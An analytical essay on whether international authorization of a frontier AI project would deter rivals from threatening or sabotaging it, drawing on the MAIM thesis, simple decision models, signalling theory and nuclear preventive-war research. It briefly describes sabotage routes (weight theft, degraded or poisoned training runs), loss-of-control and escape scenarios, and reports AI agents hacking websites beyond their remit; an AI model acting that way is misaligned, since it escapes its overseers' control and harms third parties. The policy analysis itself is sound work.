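# Does legal authorization reduce rivals' incentive to threaten an AI project?

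## What it means to authorize or threaten an AI project

International authorization of an AI project, or a mandate, is a formal decision by an international body or a group of states that a named project may proceed on stated terms. Some strategists expect governments to threaten, sabotage or even bomb a rival's most advanced AI work rather than let it finish. A mandate might make that less likely if it gave other governments a reason to leave the project alone. No frontier AI project appears to hold one, so arguments about its effect must rely on theory and on experience with other technologies, above all nuclear technology.

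Suppose a government plans a very large AI project, with data centers at several sites, and an international body debates the plan and approves it. The government is the project's sponsor, meaning the state (or group of states) that runs or hosts it. A rival is a state outside the project's control that could threaten, sabotage or attack it. The morning after the approval, a rival's security council meets. The sponsor has the same chips and engineers as the day before, and a finished system could do the rival just as much harm. The only new facts are the decision and the votes behind it. Should they change the mind of any council member who favored sabotage the day before?

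### The MAIM thesis

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes the best-known case for expecting such attacks. Dan Hendrycks directs the research nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang is now Meta's chief AI officer. They describe a condition they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which any state that makes an aggressive bid for dominance through AI can expect its rivals to disable the project before it nears completion. The name is based on the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age.

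Hendrycks and colleagues start from superintelligence, AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that alone possessed it might build weapons nobody else could counter, perhaps including some that made its rivals' nuclear deterrents ineffective. A state that tried to build it and lost control would endanger everyone. A rival therefore has reason to fear both outcomes, and it may prefer a preventive attack, which is force or sabotage now to stop another state from becoming stronger later. Hendrycks and colleagues point to the early 1960s, when the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program.

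*Superintelligence Strategy* treats an intelligence recursion as the most important event to deter. In a recursion, AI research is fully autonomous, and AI systems design their successors. The paper gives the example of 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. Even if they sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of AI development would fit into a year, and a rival that started a few months behind might never catch up. According to the paper, anyone who launched a recursion at full speed with today's safeguards would also probably lose control of it.

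Hendrycks and colleagues rank the possible attacks on an escalation ladder. They want governments to make the rungs known in advance, so that nobody mistakes limited sabotage for the start of a war.

| Rung | Examples |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Spying on developers' workplace messages, staff devices and facilities |
| Covert sabotage | Stealing model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained system), quietly degrading training runs, making chips fail more often |
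| Overt cyberattack | Attacking data centers or their power plants through their computer systems, deleting code |
| Physical attack | Striking data centers or their power plants |
| Broader hostilities | Attacking many data centers at once, threatening targets that have nothing to do with AI |

In the Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) account, physical strikes are probably unnecessary. Training runs are hard to predict even when nobody interferes, so sabotage can pass for an ordinary failure. If a mandate worked by making an attack politically damaging, it would deter a government that was thinking of bombing a data center much more than one that was corrupting training data and expected never to be caught. In the same account, a single rival that finds the risk unacceptable is enough to bring a project down, so a widely supported mandate would still leave the project exposed to one capable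 state that rejected it.

Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect the standoff to last indefinitely. In a later period of economic growth and détente, they write, a "slow, multilaterally supervised intelligence recursion" could develop superintelligence, with a low tolerance for risk and negotiated sharing of the benefits. Their deterrence is supposed to prevent this same activity, so on their view the technology alone does not make a project a target. How fast the project moves, who supervises it and who gains from it also matter, and a project that other powers had accepted on these points might escape attack. They do not say whether acceptance would need a legal form, though "supervised" implies more than a vote of approval.

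### Doubts about the thesis

If the threats behind MAIM are not credible, there is less threat for a mandate to remove. Hendrycks and Khoja, both of the Center for AI Safety, collected and answered the main objections to MAIM in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). They were arguing against the critics, so their summaries may understate the objections.

Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney question whether one state could gain a decisive lead, given that the United States and China are probably only months apart. They and David Abecassis also doubt that governments have the foresight to take aggressive measures in time. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that recursive AI development could turn a short lead into a large one, and that intelligence agencies and cyber commands routinely spy on rivals and prepare attacks. The second reply is persuasive for the lowest levels of escalation, but it does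 not show that a president or a party secretary would order the power cut to another great power's data centers.

Iskander Rehman, a political scientist at the research organization RAND, and his colleagues raise a different objection. They argue that even a credible threat may fail to deter, because a state that halts its own program loses about as much as a state whose program is sabotaged. Abecassis makes a similar point. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that threats can be useful even against a state that keeps racing. If rivals tie their threats specifically to a recursion, the sponsor has a reason to choose a less dangerous method. A sponsor that spends heavily on protecting its data centers also has less left for research.

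Rehman and colleagues also worry that states might attack prematurely on bad intelligence. Jason Ross Arnold worries that governments can see little of one another's AI work and that capabilities might jump suddenly. Hendrycks and Khoja concede that these problems raise the odds of conflict, but they blame the race for superintelligence, which they say creates the risk with or without MAIM.

These objections have different consequences for a mandate. If Wildeford and Delaney are right, the rival had little reason to attack in the first place, so its restraint after the vote would not show that the vote worked. If Rehman and colleagues are right, the sponsor keeps building under threat and the rival may well carry the threat out, which leaves a great deal for a mandate to prevent. If the main problem is poor visibility, the mandate's effect depends on whether it comes with a way to see inside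 the project.

### Permission, terms and inspection

The word "authorization" can cover very different documents. The most limited kind gives only legal permission, with an international body declaring that the sponsor may go ahead. This bears on an existing dispute about MAIM. Rehman and colleagues call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja say that this mistakes self-defense for aggression, that the bid for dominance is the coercive act, and that other states could treat it as an act of war. They expect more people to agree as governments grasp the stakes. Permission from an international body would make Hendrycks and Khoja's argument harder to use against the authorized project, since the sponsor would no longer be acting alone, but it would not make the project any less dangerous.

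A fuller mandate adds binding terms, which are duties the sponsor accepts in return. The body in the example might cap the project's computing power, forbid a recursion without a second vote, and require the sponsor to share the economic gains. These terms address the rival's fears, but the sponsor may be far stronger by the time it wants to break them, and a state cannot credibly promise not to use power it will gain later (the commitment problem). The speed of a recursion could weaken the terms further. Abecassis argues that a recursion might run its course in days or weeks, too fast for rivals to respond, while Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections range from months to years. On the shorter estimate, the rival would have almost no time to act on a breach of a recursion ban, even if it learned of the breach at once.

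The sponsor may also agree to inspection, so that other states can check whether it is keeping the terms. A worried rival would want intrusive transparency, meaning inspection or monitoring deep enough to show what the project is doing, beyond what the sponsor declares. Hendrycks and colleagues want inspection to help governments tell a destabilizing project from a data center that only runs consumer services. They add that the threat of attack gives rivals the leverage to demand inspection.

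Approval, limits and inspection can each exist without the others. A body can approve a project without imposing conditions, or set strict limits that nobody checks, and inspectors can visit a project that no international body has approved. This makes the effect of legal authorization hard to isolate. If a rival became less hostile after a project's sponsor had obtained permission, accepted limits and admitted inspectors, the inspections alone might explain the change.

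Authorization also differs from joint ownership, because the sponsor keeps control of the project and rivals stay outside it. Hendrycks and colleagues mention proposals for a "CERN for AI", an international consortium that would itself lead AI development. Rivals that joined such a consortium would have a share in the project.

### Two views of what law can do

Realism in international relations starts from the absence of any authority above states. Because governments can't rely on anyone to rescue them, they look to their own strength and watch what others are able to do. Hendrycks and colleagues reason this way when they argue that a treaty to halt AI development would be "toothless" without verification, because each side would fear the other's secret work and continue its own, and that states would break their word without the threat of force. A realist on the rival's security council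 would check whether the mandate changed the sponsor's capabilities or the rival's access to the project. If it changed neither, the realist would advise the council to decide as it would have without the mandate.

Institutionalists, a school associated with the political scientist Robert Keohane, also accept that there is no world government, but they hold that rules and organizations change what governments find worthwhile. A standing body can collect information that states would not trust one another to supply. Its rules define violations in advance, and because its members expect to deal with one another for years, a government that cheats now puts later bargains at risk. An institutionalist on the same council would ask how the states that voted for the mandate would respond to an attack, and whether the rival might later want the same protection for its own project.

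### Where matters stand in late 2026

The United States and China are the two leading AI powers, and the closest they have come to an international arrangement on AI is a dialogue. Its first session took place in September 2026 as part of the US-China trade consultations, according to a Chinese commerce ministry statement reported in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). During Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States later that month, the governments agreed to establish the dialogue formally and to open a communication channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) presents the two official texts side by side, and they nearly match, except that the White House writes "super intelligence" where the Chinese government writes "AI".

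Neither text mentions the approval of projects. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was also unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what notice each side would give. A working channel could still keep an accident from being mistaken for a step on MAIM's escalation ladder. OpenAI has acknowledged that its autonomous agents hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, warned that if agents like these got into sensitive American or Chinese systems, it is unclear how one government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way.

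The governments had promised another round by November. Donald Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the next day the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement from the talks contains the agreement. The Chinese foreign ministry's more cautious account refers to keeping AI under human control but does not mention specific limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*.

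The Shenzhen meeting does not seem to have been the promised round. Five days later, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next dialogue as due in November, and 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* gave the date as the 27th. No account of a session on that day, or of any result, had been found at the time of writing.

Even a successful round of talks would probably have had little to do with authorization. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary drawing on people close to the Chinese negotiators, named three likely subjects: a common system for grading AI risks, rules for reporting incidents such as a model escaping control, and a greater voice for other countries. Bessent expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".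 Trump said in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

No international body appears to have a procedure for approving a frontier AI project. The United Nations Security Council might improvise one, since it can adopt decisions that bind every member state. But the United States and China each hold a veto, so a mandate for either country's project would need the other to vote for it or abstain. A rival that let such a resolution pass would probably have decided to tolerate the project before the vote.

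## How a rival decides whether to threaten or attack

A government thinking of attacking another state's AI project has to judge whether the attack would work, how likely the finished project is to harm it, how bad the harm would be and what the attack would cost. A simple rule combines these judgments. The rival attacks if

s × P × L > C

Here s is the chance that the attack works, P is the chance that the finished project harms the rival, L is the size of that harm, and C is the rival's loss from attacking, including from retaliation, sanctions and political trouble at home. The left side is the harm the rival can expect to avert. L and C are measured in the same arbitrary unit. All four values are the rival's own estimates and may be wrong.

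P combines the two dangers in the MAIM account: hostile use by the sponsor and loss of control. L would be greatest if the sponsor's AI could also defeat the rival's nuclear deterrent.

A rival might put P quite low. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* gives several reasons, taking China as the rival and the United States as the sponsor. China might expect to keep up by stealing American models. Even a superintelligence might fail to disable every Chinese warhead, and China could launch the few dozen that survived. And if the United States could crush China, it might still decide that a confrontation wasn't worth the lost trade and growth. All of these reasons would apply without a mandate.

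### The running example

Suppose the rival gives an attack an even chance of working (s = 0.5). It puts the chance of hostile use at 0.30 and the chance of loss of control at 0.05, so P = 0.35. The harm is L = 100 and the cost of attacking is C = 12. These numbers are illustrative.

Now an international body approves the project. The rival may treat the vote as some evidence of the sponsor's intentions and lower its estimate of hostile use to 0.20. Its estimate of loss of control stays at 0.05, because a vote doesn't make the engineers more careful, so P falls to 0.25. Or the rival may expect the states that voted for the project to punish an attack, which raises C to 17.

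| Case | s × P × L | C | Does the rival attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mandate | 0.5 × 0.35 × 100 = 17.5 | 12 | Yes |
| Mandate only lowers P | 0.5 × 0.25 × 100 = 12.5 | 12 | Yes |
| Mandate only raises C | 0.5 × 0.35 × 100 = 17.5 | 17 | Yes |
| Mandate does both | 0.5 × 0.25 × 100 = 12.5 | 17 | No |
| Mandate does both, but L doubles | 0.5 × 0.25 × 200 = 25 | 17 | Yes |

The example uses narrow margins to show that two modest changes can together deter an attack that neither would deter alone. If C had started at 13, the fall in P would have been enough without any rise in C. If C had started at 5, the attack would have remained worthwhile (12.5 > 10) even after a mandate that lowered P to 0.25 and added 5 to C.

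In the last row, the rival learns that the finished system may be able to find its missile submarines, one of the possibilities that Hendrycks and colleagues raise. L doubles, and the rival attacks even though the mandate is intact and every state that voted for it still supports it. C would now have to be more than 25 to hold the rival back.

### What the rule leaves out

The rule describes a single attack that either ends the project or fails, but a rival whose first attack fails can try again. In the base case, the first attack has a net value of 5.5 (17.5 − 12). It fails half the time, so the option of a second attack adds 2.75 if conditions stay the same. The option is probably worth less than that, because a sponsor that has survived one attack will guard its sites better.

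Many attacks would only delay a project. In Delaney's analysis, sabotage counts if it delays American AI development by at least six months. If such a delay spared the rival only 60 percent of the harm, the left side of the rule would fall from 17.5 to 10.5, and an attack with a downside of 12 would no longer be worthwhile. But a rival can sometimes gain time without damaging anything. Delaney notes that China could plant malicious code in a training run, or just claim to have done so, and the United States might then hesitate to trust its own model with military work.

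C is also unlikely to stay fixed, because a sponsor that has lost its largest data center will probably retaliate harder than one whose guards caught the saboteurs at the gate. If C were 20 after a successful attack and 4 after a failed one, it would still average 12 at s = 0.5. A better plan with s = 0.8 would raise that average to 16.8, so the added retaliation would offset part of the benefit of a more effective attack.

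Finally, the rival can choose among several kinds of attack. Suppose it could secretly corrupt the project's training data, with s = 0.2 and C = 3. Without a mandate, this sabotage has a net value of 4 (7 − 3), less than the 5.5 from the open attack, so the rival attacks openly. Under the mandate that lowers P and raises C, the open attack has a net value of −4.5. For the sabotage, C stays at 3 as long as nobody traces it, so its net value is 2 (5 − 3). The rival therefore switches from open attack to sabotage, which may well be an improvement but still harms the project.

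### When a threat pays

A threat is a demand that the sponsor stop or accept limits, with an attack to follow if it refuses. It works only if the sponsor chooses to give in. The rule for threats is therefore different. A threat pays if

π × G > (1 − π) × K

where π is the chance that the sponsor yields, G is the rival's gain if it does, and K is the cost to the rival if the sponsor defies it. G equals P × L, the whole expected harm, since s drops out when the sponsor stops the project itself. K includes the advantage of surprise that the rival gave away and any audience costs, the political price a leader pays for making a threat and then backing down.

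In the running example, G is 35. With π = 0.3 and K = 8, the rival makes the threat because πG (10.5) exceeds (1 − π)K (5.6). A mandate that lowers P to 0.25 also lowers G to 25. If it also makes the sponsor less willing to yield, so that π falls to 0.2, the rival does not threaten (5.0 < 6.4). Again, neither change is enough alone. The rival would still threaten if only G fell (7.5 > 5.6) or if only π fell (7.0 > 6.4).

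A mandate could make the sponsor less willing to give in to threats, because other governments have publicly backed the project and the sponsor may doubt that anyone would dare attack it. But a mandate with conditions might make it easier to give in. Delaney notes that a government that gave in to threats could present the decision as its own response to safety worries. Under a conditional mandate, the sponsor could say it was pausing to satisfy the international body. In that case π would rise, and threats would become more attractive.

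Nobody knows what π would be in a real crisis. Delaney puts the chance that the United States would back down at about 60 percent, but he assumes that China already expects to lose its power and has begun serious sabotage. At π = 0.6, the mandate in the example would not come close to stopping the threat (15 > 3.2). However, China has issued many "final warnings" without following through, and Delaney thinks the United States might mistake a serious threat for another bluff. Gradual escalation would be more convincing.

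### Why fewer threats may not mean fewer attacks

The sponsor could be wrong to conclude that the danger has passed if a rival stops making threats after a mandate, because π affects the value of a threat but not the rule for attacks. For example, if a mandate lowers P to 0.25 and π to 0.2 but leaves C at 12 because no government is prepared to punish an attack, the rival no longer gains from threatening (5.0 < 6.4) but still gains from attacking (12.5 > 12).

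The mandate can even make an attack more likely. Without it, the rival's best plan is to threaten first and attack if the sponsor refuses. This plan has an expected value of 8.75, because the rival has a 0.3 chance of gaining 35 and a 0.7 chance of losing 8 on the failed threat and then making an attack worth 5.5. Attacking without warning is worth only 5.5. With the mandate, threatening first is worth −1 and attacking without warning is worth 0.5, so the rival attacks without warning. The chance of an attack therefore rises from 70 percent to 100 percent.

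This result depends on a threat harming the rival even when the rival follows it with an attack. If most of K were the embarrassment of backing down, a rival that meant to attack anyway would lose little by threatening first. The result also disappears if the mandate raises C to 17, because the rival then gains from neither a threat nor an attack.

The two decisions affect each other in practice. A sponsor that thinks the rival would lose too much by attacking has less reason to yield, so a higher C will tend to lower π. Delaney also allows for the reverse, since China may be less willing to attack if it expects the United States to escalate. He still treats his main estimates as largely independent: 70 percent that China expects to lose nearly all its power, 60 percent that it then acts, and 60 percent that the United States backs down. Their product is about 25 percent, his estimate of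 the chance that MAIM delays AI development by at least six months.

### What published models treat as decisive

Political scientists have modeled preventive attack mainly for nuclear weapons, so applying their models to AI is an inference. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) questions the common view that a large and rapid shift in power is enough to cause a preventive war. That view fits shifts that come from economic growth, but most large and rapid shifts come from military investments, which a government can decide not to make. If its adversary can see the decision perfectly, the threat of preventive war deters the investment and there is peace. But when a state can hide the investment and hopes to finish the weapon before it is discovered, its adversary knows this and may strike without conclusive evidence.

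On this account, s × P × L > C does not by itself lead to an attack, because a sponsor that expects the rival to discover its project and attack may never start it. The account also implies that a mandate that raises C would protect dishonest sponsors as well as honest ones, and would weaken the threat that had discouraged dangerous projects.

Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favors an international halt to frontier AI. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), they argue that threats of sabotage can keep AI development slow and stable only if states can see into one another's projects and have good ways to disrupt them. Both conditions probably hold while frontier training needs many thousands of advanced chips, but Barnett and Scher warn that this could change.

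Secrecy is harder for a rival to interpret. Jelnov and colleagues (2017) use a model much like Debs and Monteiro's, in which the attacker's intelligence is sometimes wrong, but add uncertainty about the other government's preferences. Some governments have far more to lose than others by opening their facilities. Before the 2003 war, many people even in Iraq's ruling circle believed that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction, and revealing that he had none would have weakened him. A rival that raised P whenever a sponsor refused inspection could therefore be making a mistake.

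*A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe, 2016) models when a state would attack a rival's weapons program. The program has two stages, and the observing state has imperfect intelligence about it. If the observer learns that the program is still in the first stage, it can wait. If it learns that the program has reached the second stage, it attacks, provided it would rather fight than let the rival get the weapon. If it learns nothing, its suspicion grows. When each stage has a one-in-five chance of completion in any period, the model's formula gives a 17 percent probability that the program has reached the second stage after one period without news, 50 percent after five and 67 percent after ten. The observer may eventually attack on suspicion alone, even though the program is still in the first stage.

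A simpler version of the model, with only one stage, gives a condition for immediate war:

[δλ / (1 − δ)] × (p − pₙ − c₁ − c₂) > 1 − p + c₁

The observer's expected share of the disputed goods in a war is p before the other state has the weapon and pₙ afterward. War costs the observer c₁ and the other state c₂. The program succeeds in each period with probability λ. The number δ, between 0 and 1, measures how much the two states care about the future. The second bracket is the shift in power minus the total cost of war. If the cost is larger, the bracket is negative and the observer never attacks.

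In one simulation, Bas and Coe set p at 0.9, pₙ at 0.55, the two costs at 0.05 and 0.01, and δ at 0.8. With these values, the right side of the simpler condition is 0.15, and the observer's choice depends on the program's speed, λ. If λ = 0.1, the left side is 0.116 and the observer tolerates the program. If λ = 0.2, the left side is 0.232 and the observer attacks at once, even though the weapon is no more dangerous. By analogy, a mandate that slowed an AI project might prevent an attack even if it did nothing to make the finished system safer. But Bas and Coe warn that slowing a nuclear program can make the weapon more likely in the end, because the observer may wait longer before attacking.

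They also find that only a large enough change in the cost of war or the size of the power shift affects when the observer attacks. This supports the pattern in the running example, where a mandate could affect the rival's calculation without changing its decision.

Bas and Coe are less hopeful than Debs and Monteiro about better information. In their model, better monitoring prevents some mistaken wars, but it also catches more programs in the second stage and generally makes war more likely. Debs and Monteiro's observer can deter a state from investing, while Bas and Coe's tolerates early investment, so the other state always has a reason to continue. An AI rival that objected to the first data center would resemble Debs and Monteiro's observer, and one that waited for signs of an intelligence recursion would resemble Bas and Coe's.

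Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives* (2017) summarizes Bas and Coe's test of their argument on 219 cases. In peacetime, a preventive attack occurred in about 6 percent of cases when estimates put a nuclear program less than four years from success, and in 1.9 percent when they put it further away. Serious consideration of an attack was more than 14 times as likely when success seemed near. This pattern fits their model, but attacks were rare even then. The evidence is limited because Bas and Coe relied mainly on American intelligence estimates, even where another country was the likely attacker, and had to judge which strikes were preventive. They excluded the American and British strikes on Iraq in 1993 and 1998, for example, as punishment for breaking the Gulf War settlement.

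The 2016 model assumes that the two states cannot make a deal. Bas and Coe later drop this assumption and find that a deal is possible only if the states would otherwise face costly conflict. Deals are most likely when a program is rudimentary or seems close to success. Sanctions enforce an early deal. A late deal has to offer the state running the program more, and the threat of immediate conflict enforces it. A state that expects the better offer later will refuse the early deal and keep building. If an AI mandate with binding terms works like such a deal, a sponsor with nothing to fear from its rivals would have little reason to accept the terms.

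Bas and Coe's war condition has no separate term for legality. International condemnation can count as part of the cost of war, and a mandate might affect other terms indirectly. The table lists the ways legality could affect the two decision rules, with the base values of the running example.

| Term | Base value | How a mandate could change it |
|---|---|---|
| s, chance that an attack works | 0.5 | Disclosure of sites could help an attacker; help from other states with security could hinder one |
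| P, hostile use | 0.30 | The sponsor's acceptance of the terms could reveal something about its intentions; enforceable limits could restrict what it does later |
| P, loss of control | 0.05 | Safety conditions or a slower pace could reduce the danger |
| L, size of the harm | 100 | Limits on the system's capabilities or a share in the gains could leave the rival with less to lose |
| C, cost of attacking | 12 | Other states could condemn or punish an attack; the rival's own public could object to it |
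| π, chance that the sponsor yields | 0.3 | Foreign support could make the sponsor hold out; the mandate's conditions could give it an excuse to pause |
| G, gain if the sponsor yields | 35 | Changes with P and L |
| K, cost if the sponsor defies the threat | 8 | A failed threat against an approved project could isolate the rival and embarrass its leaders more |

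## What a mandate tells a rival about intentions

The running example assumes that a mandate lowers the rival's estimated probability of hostile use from 0.30 to 0.20. A rival should revise its estimate only if the mandate is evidence of what the sponsor wants, and realists have long argued that it isn't.

### The realist argument

The best-known version comes from *The False Promise of International Institutions* (1994), in which John Mearsheimer, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, disputes the hope that bodies such as NATO and the European Community could keep the peace after the Cold War. Realists usually start from the absence of any authority above states. Mearsheimer adds four assumptions: every state has some capacity to attack, no state can be certain of another's intentions, states want above all to survive, and they think strategically about how to do so. Together,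 these assumptions give states reason to fear one another and to seek as much power as they can relative to others.

The assumption about intentions matters most for a mandate. Mearsheimer accepts that a state may be reliably peaceful, but he argues that other states can't confirm this and that its intentions can be "benign one day and malign the next". A prudent government therefore plans around what the other state could do. Hendrycks and Khoja reason the same way about AI, writing that Russia would not be reassured if the United States said a superintelligence was only for peaceful purposes.

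Mearsheimer defines institutions as rules that states negotiate for how they should cooperate and compete. He argues that the most powerful states shape these rules to keep or increase their share of power, so the rules mostly reflect the existing balance of power. He credits the balance between the two superpowers, rather than NATO, with keeping the peace in Cold War Europe, and he regards NATO as essentially an American tool. His view suggests that a rival would treat an AI project's mandate mainly as evidence of the sponsor's influence. A government that can win the votes for its own project has shown that it is powerful, and this would do little to reassure the rival.

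Mearsheimer accepts that states cooperate, and cites the superpowers' arms control agreements. But he argues that each state worries the other will gain more from a deal. A mandate that gave a rival a share of the profits from AI could make it richer but still leave it weaker relative to the sponsor. In his account, states also worry about cheating, which is far more dangerous in military matters than in trade because the victim may not get a chance to retaliate. And a rival wouldn't want to rely on the authorizing body's members to rescue it. Mearsheimer says the League of Nations failed all six serious tests it faced in the 1930s, from Manchuria to Finland.

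Mearsheimer's argument shows only that a mandate cannot make a rival certain of the sponsor's intentions. A rival deciding whether to attack weighs probabilities. Mearsheimer says that the level of fear between states varies, though it never becomes trivial, so a realist still needs to explain why a mandate would not reduce it.

### Why approval may be cheap talk

That reason comes from game theory. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, model a sender who knows something that a receiver does not. The sender sends a message, and the receiver then takes an action that affects them both. In their model, the sender reveals only a broad category into which the truth falls. Under some further assumptions, messages are more informative when the two sides want more similar things.

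In a standard example, the danger from an AI project is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and only the sponsor knows it. The rival wants its response to match the danger, while the sponsor always wants a response that is milder by d. If d is 0.1, the most the sponsor can credibly convey is whether the danger is above or below 0.7. The rival then responds with the midpoint of the range the sponsor reports, which is 0.35 or 0.85. A sponsor with a danger of exactly 0.7 would like a response of 0.6, which is halfway between the two, so it doesn't care which message it sends. Sponsors on either side of 0.7 do best by telling the truth. The cutoff is 0.5 + 2d, so when d reaches 0.25 the cutoff reaches 1 and the sponsor can't credibly convey anything.

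A sponsor that hoped to dominate its rival would want the rival not to respond, however great the danger, so it would describe its project as peaceful, just as a benign sponsor would. If the international body approves every project, the rival learns no more about the sponsor's intentions from a mandate than from that description.

Statements can sometimes be informative even when a state gives up nothing by making them. In *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, Trager argues that private threats convey information because a threat changes how other states see the sender. They may prepare for conflict or turn against it, so a state that isn't serious has reason to keep quiet. Trager's *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy* also cites Anne Sartori's argument that states protect a reputation for honest bargaining. The argument about threats does not apply easily to a mandate, because a mandate is a reassurance.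 A hostile sponsor benefits if the rival believes it and relaxes. The sponsor's only comparable risk is that applying for a mandate draws attention to a project it might have kept secret.

A more promising possibility is that a mandate is a costly signal. Fearon's (1997) *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* distinguishes two kinds. A leader can sink costs by doing something expensive at the outset, such as mobilizing troops, or tie their hands by making a commitment that will be politically damaging to break. A sponsor that spends months winning votes is sinking costs, while one that publicly accepts limits on its project is tying its hands if somebody will punish it for a breach.

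A mandate can be hard to obtain without revealing a sponsor's intentions. Suppose that applying for one sets any sponsor back 10 units in delay and diplomatic favors. The resulting freedom from attack is worth 15 to a benign sponsor and 40 to a hostile one, which expects to gain more from the finished system. Both apply, so the rival can't tell which type it faces. Now suppose the mandate also forbids using the system to coerce other states. The benign sponsor loses only 2 more units, but the hostile one loses 35 more because the terms rule out what it wanted the system for. The benign sponsor still applies (15 > 12) and the hostile one does not (40 < 45). However, a hostile sponsor that expected to break the terms without penalty would ignore the extra 35 and apply anyway.

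### How far the rival's estimate should fall

A mandate is evidence of benign intentions only if hostile sponsors obtain one less often than benign sponsors do, either because the authorizing body refuses them or because they choose not to apply.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, gives the size of the change. Suppose the rival begins with a 0.30 chance that the sponsor is hostile, and assume for now that only a hostile sponsor would use the system against it. Let h be the chance that a hostile sponsor obtains a mandate and b the chance that a benign one does. After the vote, the chance that the sponsor is hostile is

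0.30h / (0.30h + 0.70b)

If a rival initially puts the probability that a sponsor is hostile at 0.30, and benign sponsors always obtain a mandate while hostile ones do so nine times in ten, then seeing a mandate lowers that probability only to 0.27 / 0.97, or about 0.28. For it to fall to 0.20, hostile sponsors would have to obtain a mandate only seven times in twelve, which could happen if five in six applied and the authorizing body approved seven in ten of those.

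The table adds the 0.05 chance of loss of control to get P, then applies the rule for attacks with s = 0.5, L = 100 and C = 12. Benign sponsors always obtain a mandate.

| How often hostile sponsors obtain a mandate | Chance that the sponsor is hostile | P | s × P × L | Does the rival attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 0.30 | 0.35 | 17.5 | Yes |
| 9 times in 10 | 0.28 | 0.33 | 16.4 | Yes |
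| 7 times in 12 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 12.5 | Yes |
| 1 time in 2 | 0.18 | 0.23 | 11.3 | No |
| 1 time in 10 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 4.6 | No |

If the cost of attacking stays at 12, the body has to keep out or scare off almost half of all hostile sponsors before the information alone stops the attack. If other governments' support for the project raises that cost to 17, even the change to 0.28 is just enough (16.4 < 17).

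Only the ratio of h to b matters. A body that approved 35 percent of hostile sponsors and 60 percent of benign ones would also lower the rival's estimate to 0.20. A body that refused nine in ten applicants regardless of their intentions would look strict, but its approval would leave the estimate unchanged.

Mandates can also make rivals more suspicious of sponsors that lack one. With approval rates of 35 percent for hostile sponsors and 60 percent for benign ones, the chance that a sponsor without a mandate is hostile rises from 0.30 to 0.41, which makes an attack on it more attractive. Hendrycks and Khoja similarly write that if a state protects its project heavily and dismisses demands for transparency and negotiations, other states would have ample confirmation of its belligerent intentions. A mandate that is good at identifying benign projects might therefore increase the danger to projects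 without one, including benign projects whose sponsors had other reasons not to apply.

The calculation can also include Mearsheimer's point that intentions change. Suppose the rival believes that one benign government in five would turn hostile once it had the finished system, perhaps after an election or a coup. Even if hostile sponsors never obtained a mandate, the chance of hostile use would be 0.20. The attack would remain worthwhile (12.5 > 12), even though the body had judged every sponsor's present intentions correctly.

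In practice, the rival would have to guess both h and b, because no existing body has a record of judging frontier AI projects. The rival's guesses would probably depend heavily on who sat on the body.

### Approval by friends and by others

The main institutionalist reply depends on who belongs to the body. In *Coercion Through IOs* (2006), the political scientist Alexander Thompson argues that powerful states seek approval from international organizations before using force, even when they don't need the help, because approval gives other governments information about what those states intend. In his account, approval does this only if the organization's members have diverse interests.

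He borrows the idea from research on committees in the US Congress. When a committee's members all share an unusual view, other legislators learn little from its endorsement of a bill it favors, because it would have endorsed the bill anyway. They learn more from a committee with a wide range of views. Similarly, an ad hoc coalition consists of states that already agree with its leader, so outsiders learn little from its support. They learn more from the approval of the UN Security Council, which has fifteen members from different regions and can pass a resolution only with nine votes and no veto from a permanent member.

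Thompson also lists four overlapping burdens of seeking the Council's approval: a state gives up some freedom of action, spends effort on bargaining, has to wait, and exposes its later conduct to scrutiny. He argues that a more aggressive state would be unwilling to accept them, which must be true for a mandate to be informative about a state's intentions.

Thompson's evidence comes from the Gulf War of 1990–91. After Iraq invaded Kuwait, the United States and Britain were ready to enforce the UN embargo by force. They let ships through for weeks while the Soviet Union held up the resolution authorizing enforcement, and the text that passed was narrower than the Americans wanted. Later, the Soviet Union and France insisted on a pause for diplomacy before any attack. The United States waited almost four months after the invasion for permission to use force, then accepted a deadline of 15 January.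 President George H. W. Bush later wrote that occupying Iraq would have gone beyond the resolutions, though Thompson acknowledges that Bush had other reasons to stop.

Many governments were worried about American ambitions in the region. By November, every European and Arab member of the emerging coalition except Britain had made Council approval a condition of supporting an offensive. Thompson takes this as evidence that they would not have given the same support without approval. The condition alone is not enough to tell whether they learned something about American intentions or simply wanted political cover at home, and Thompson thinks both were true.

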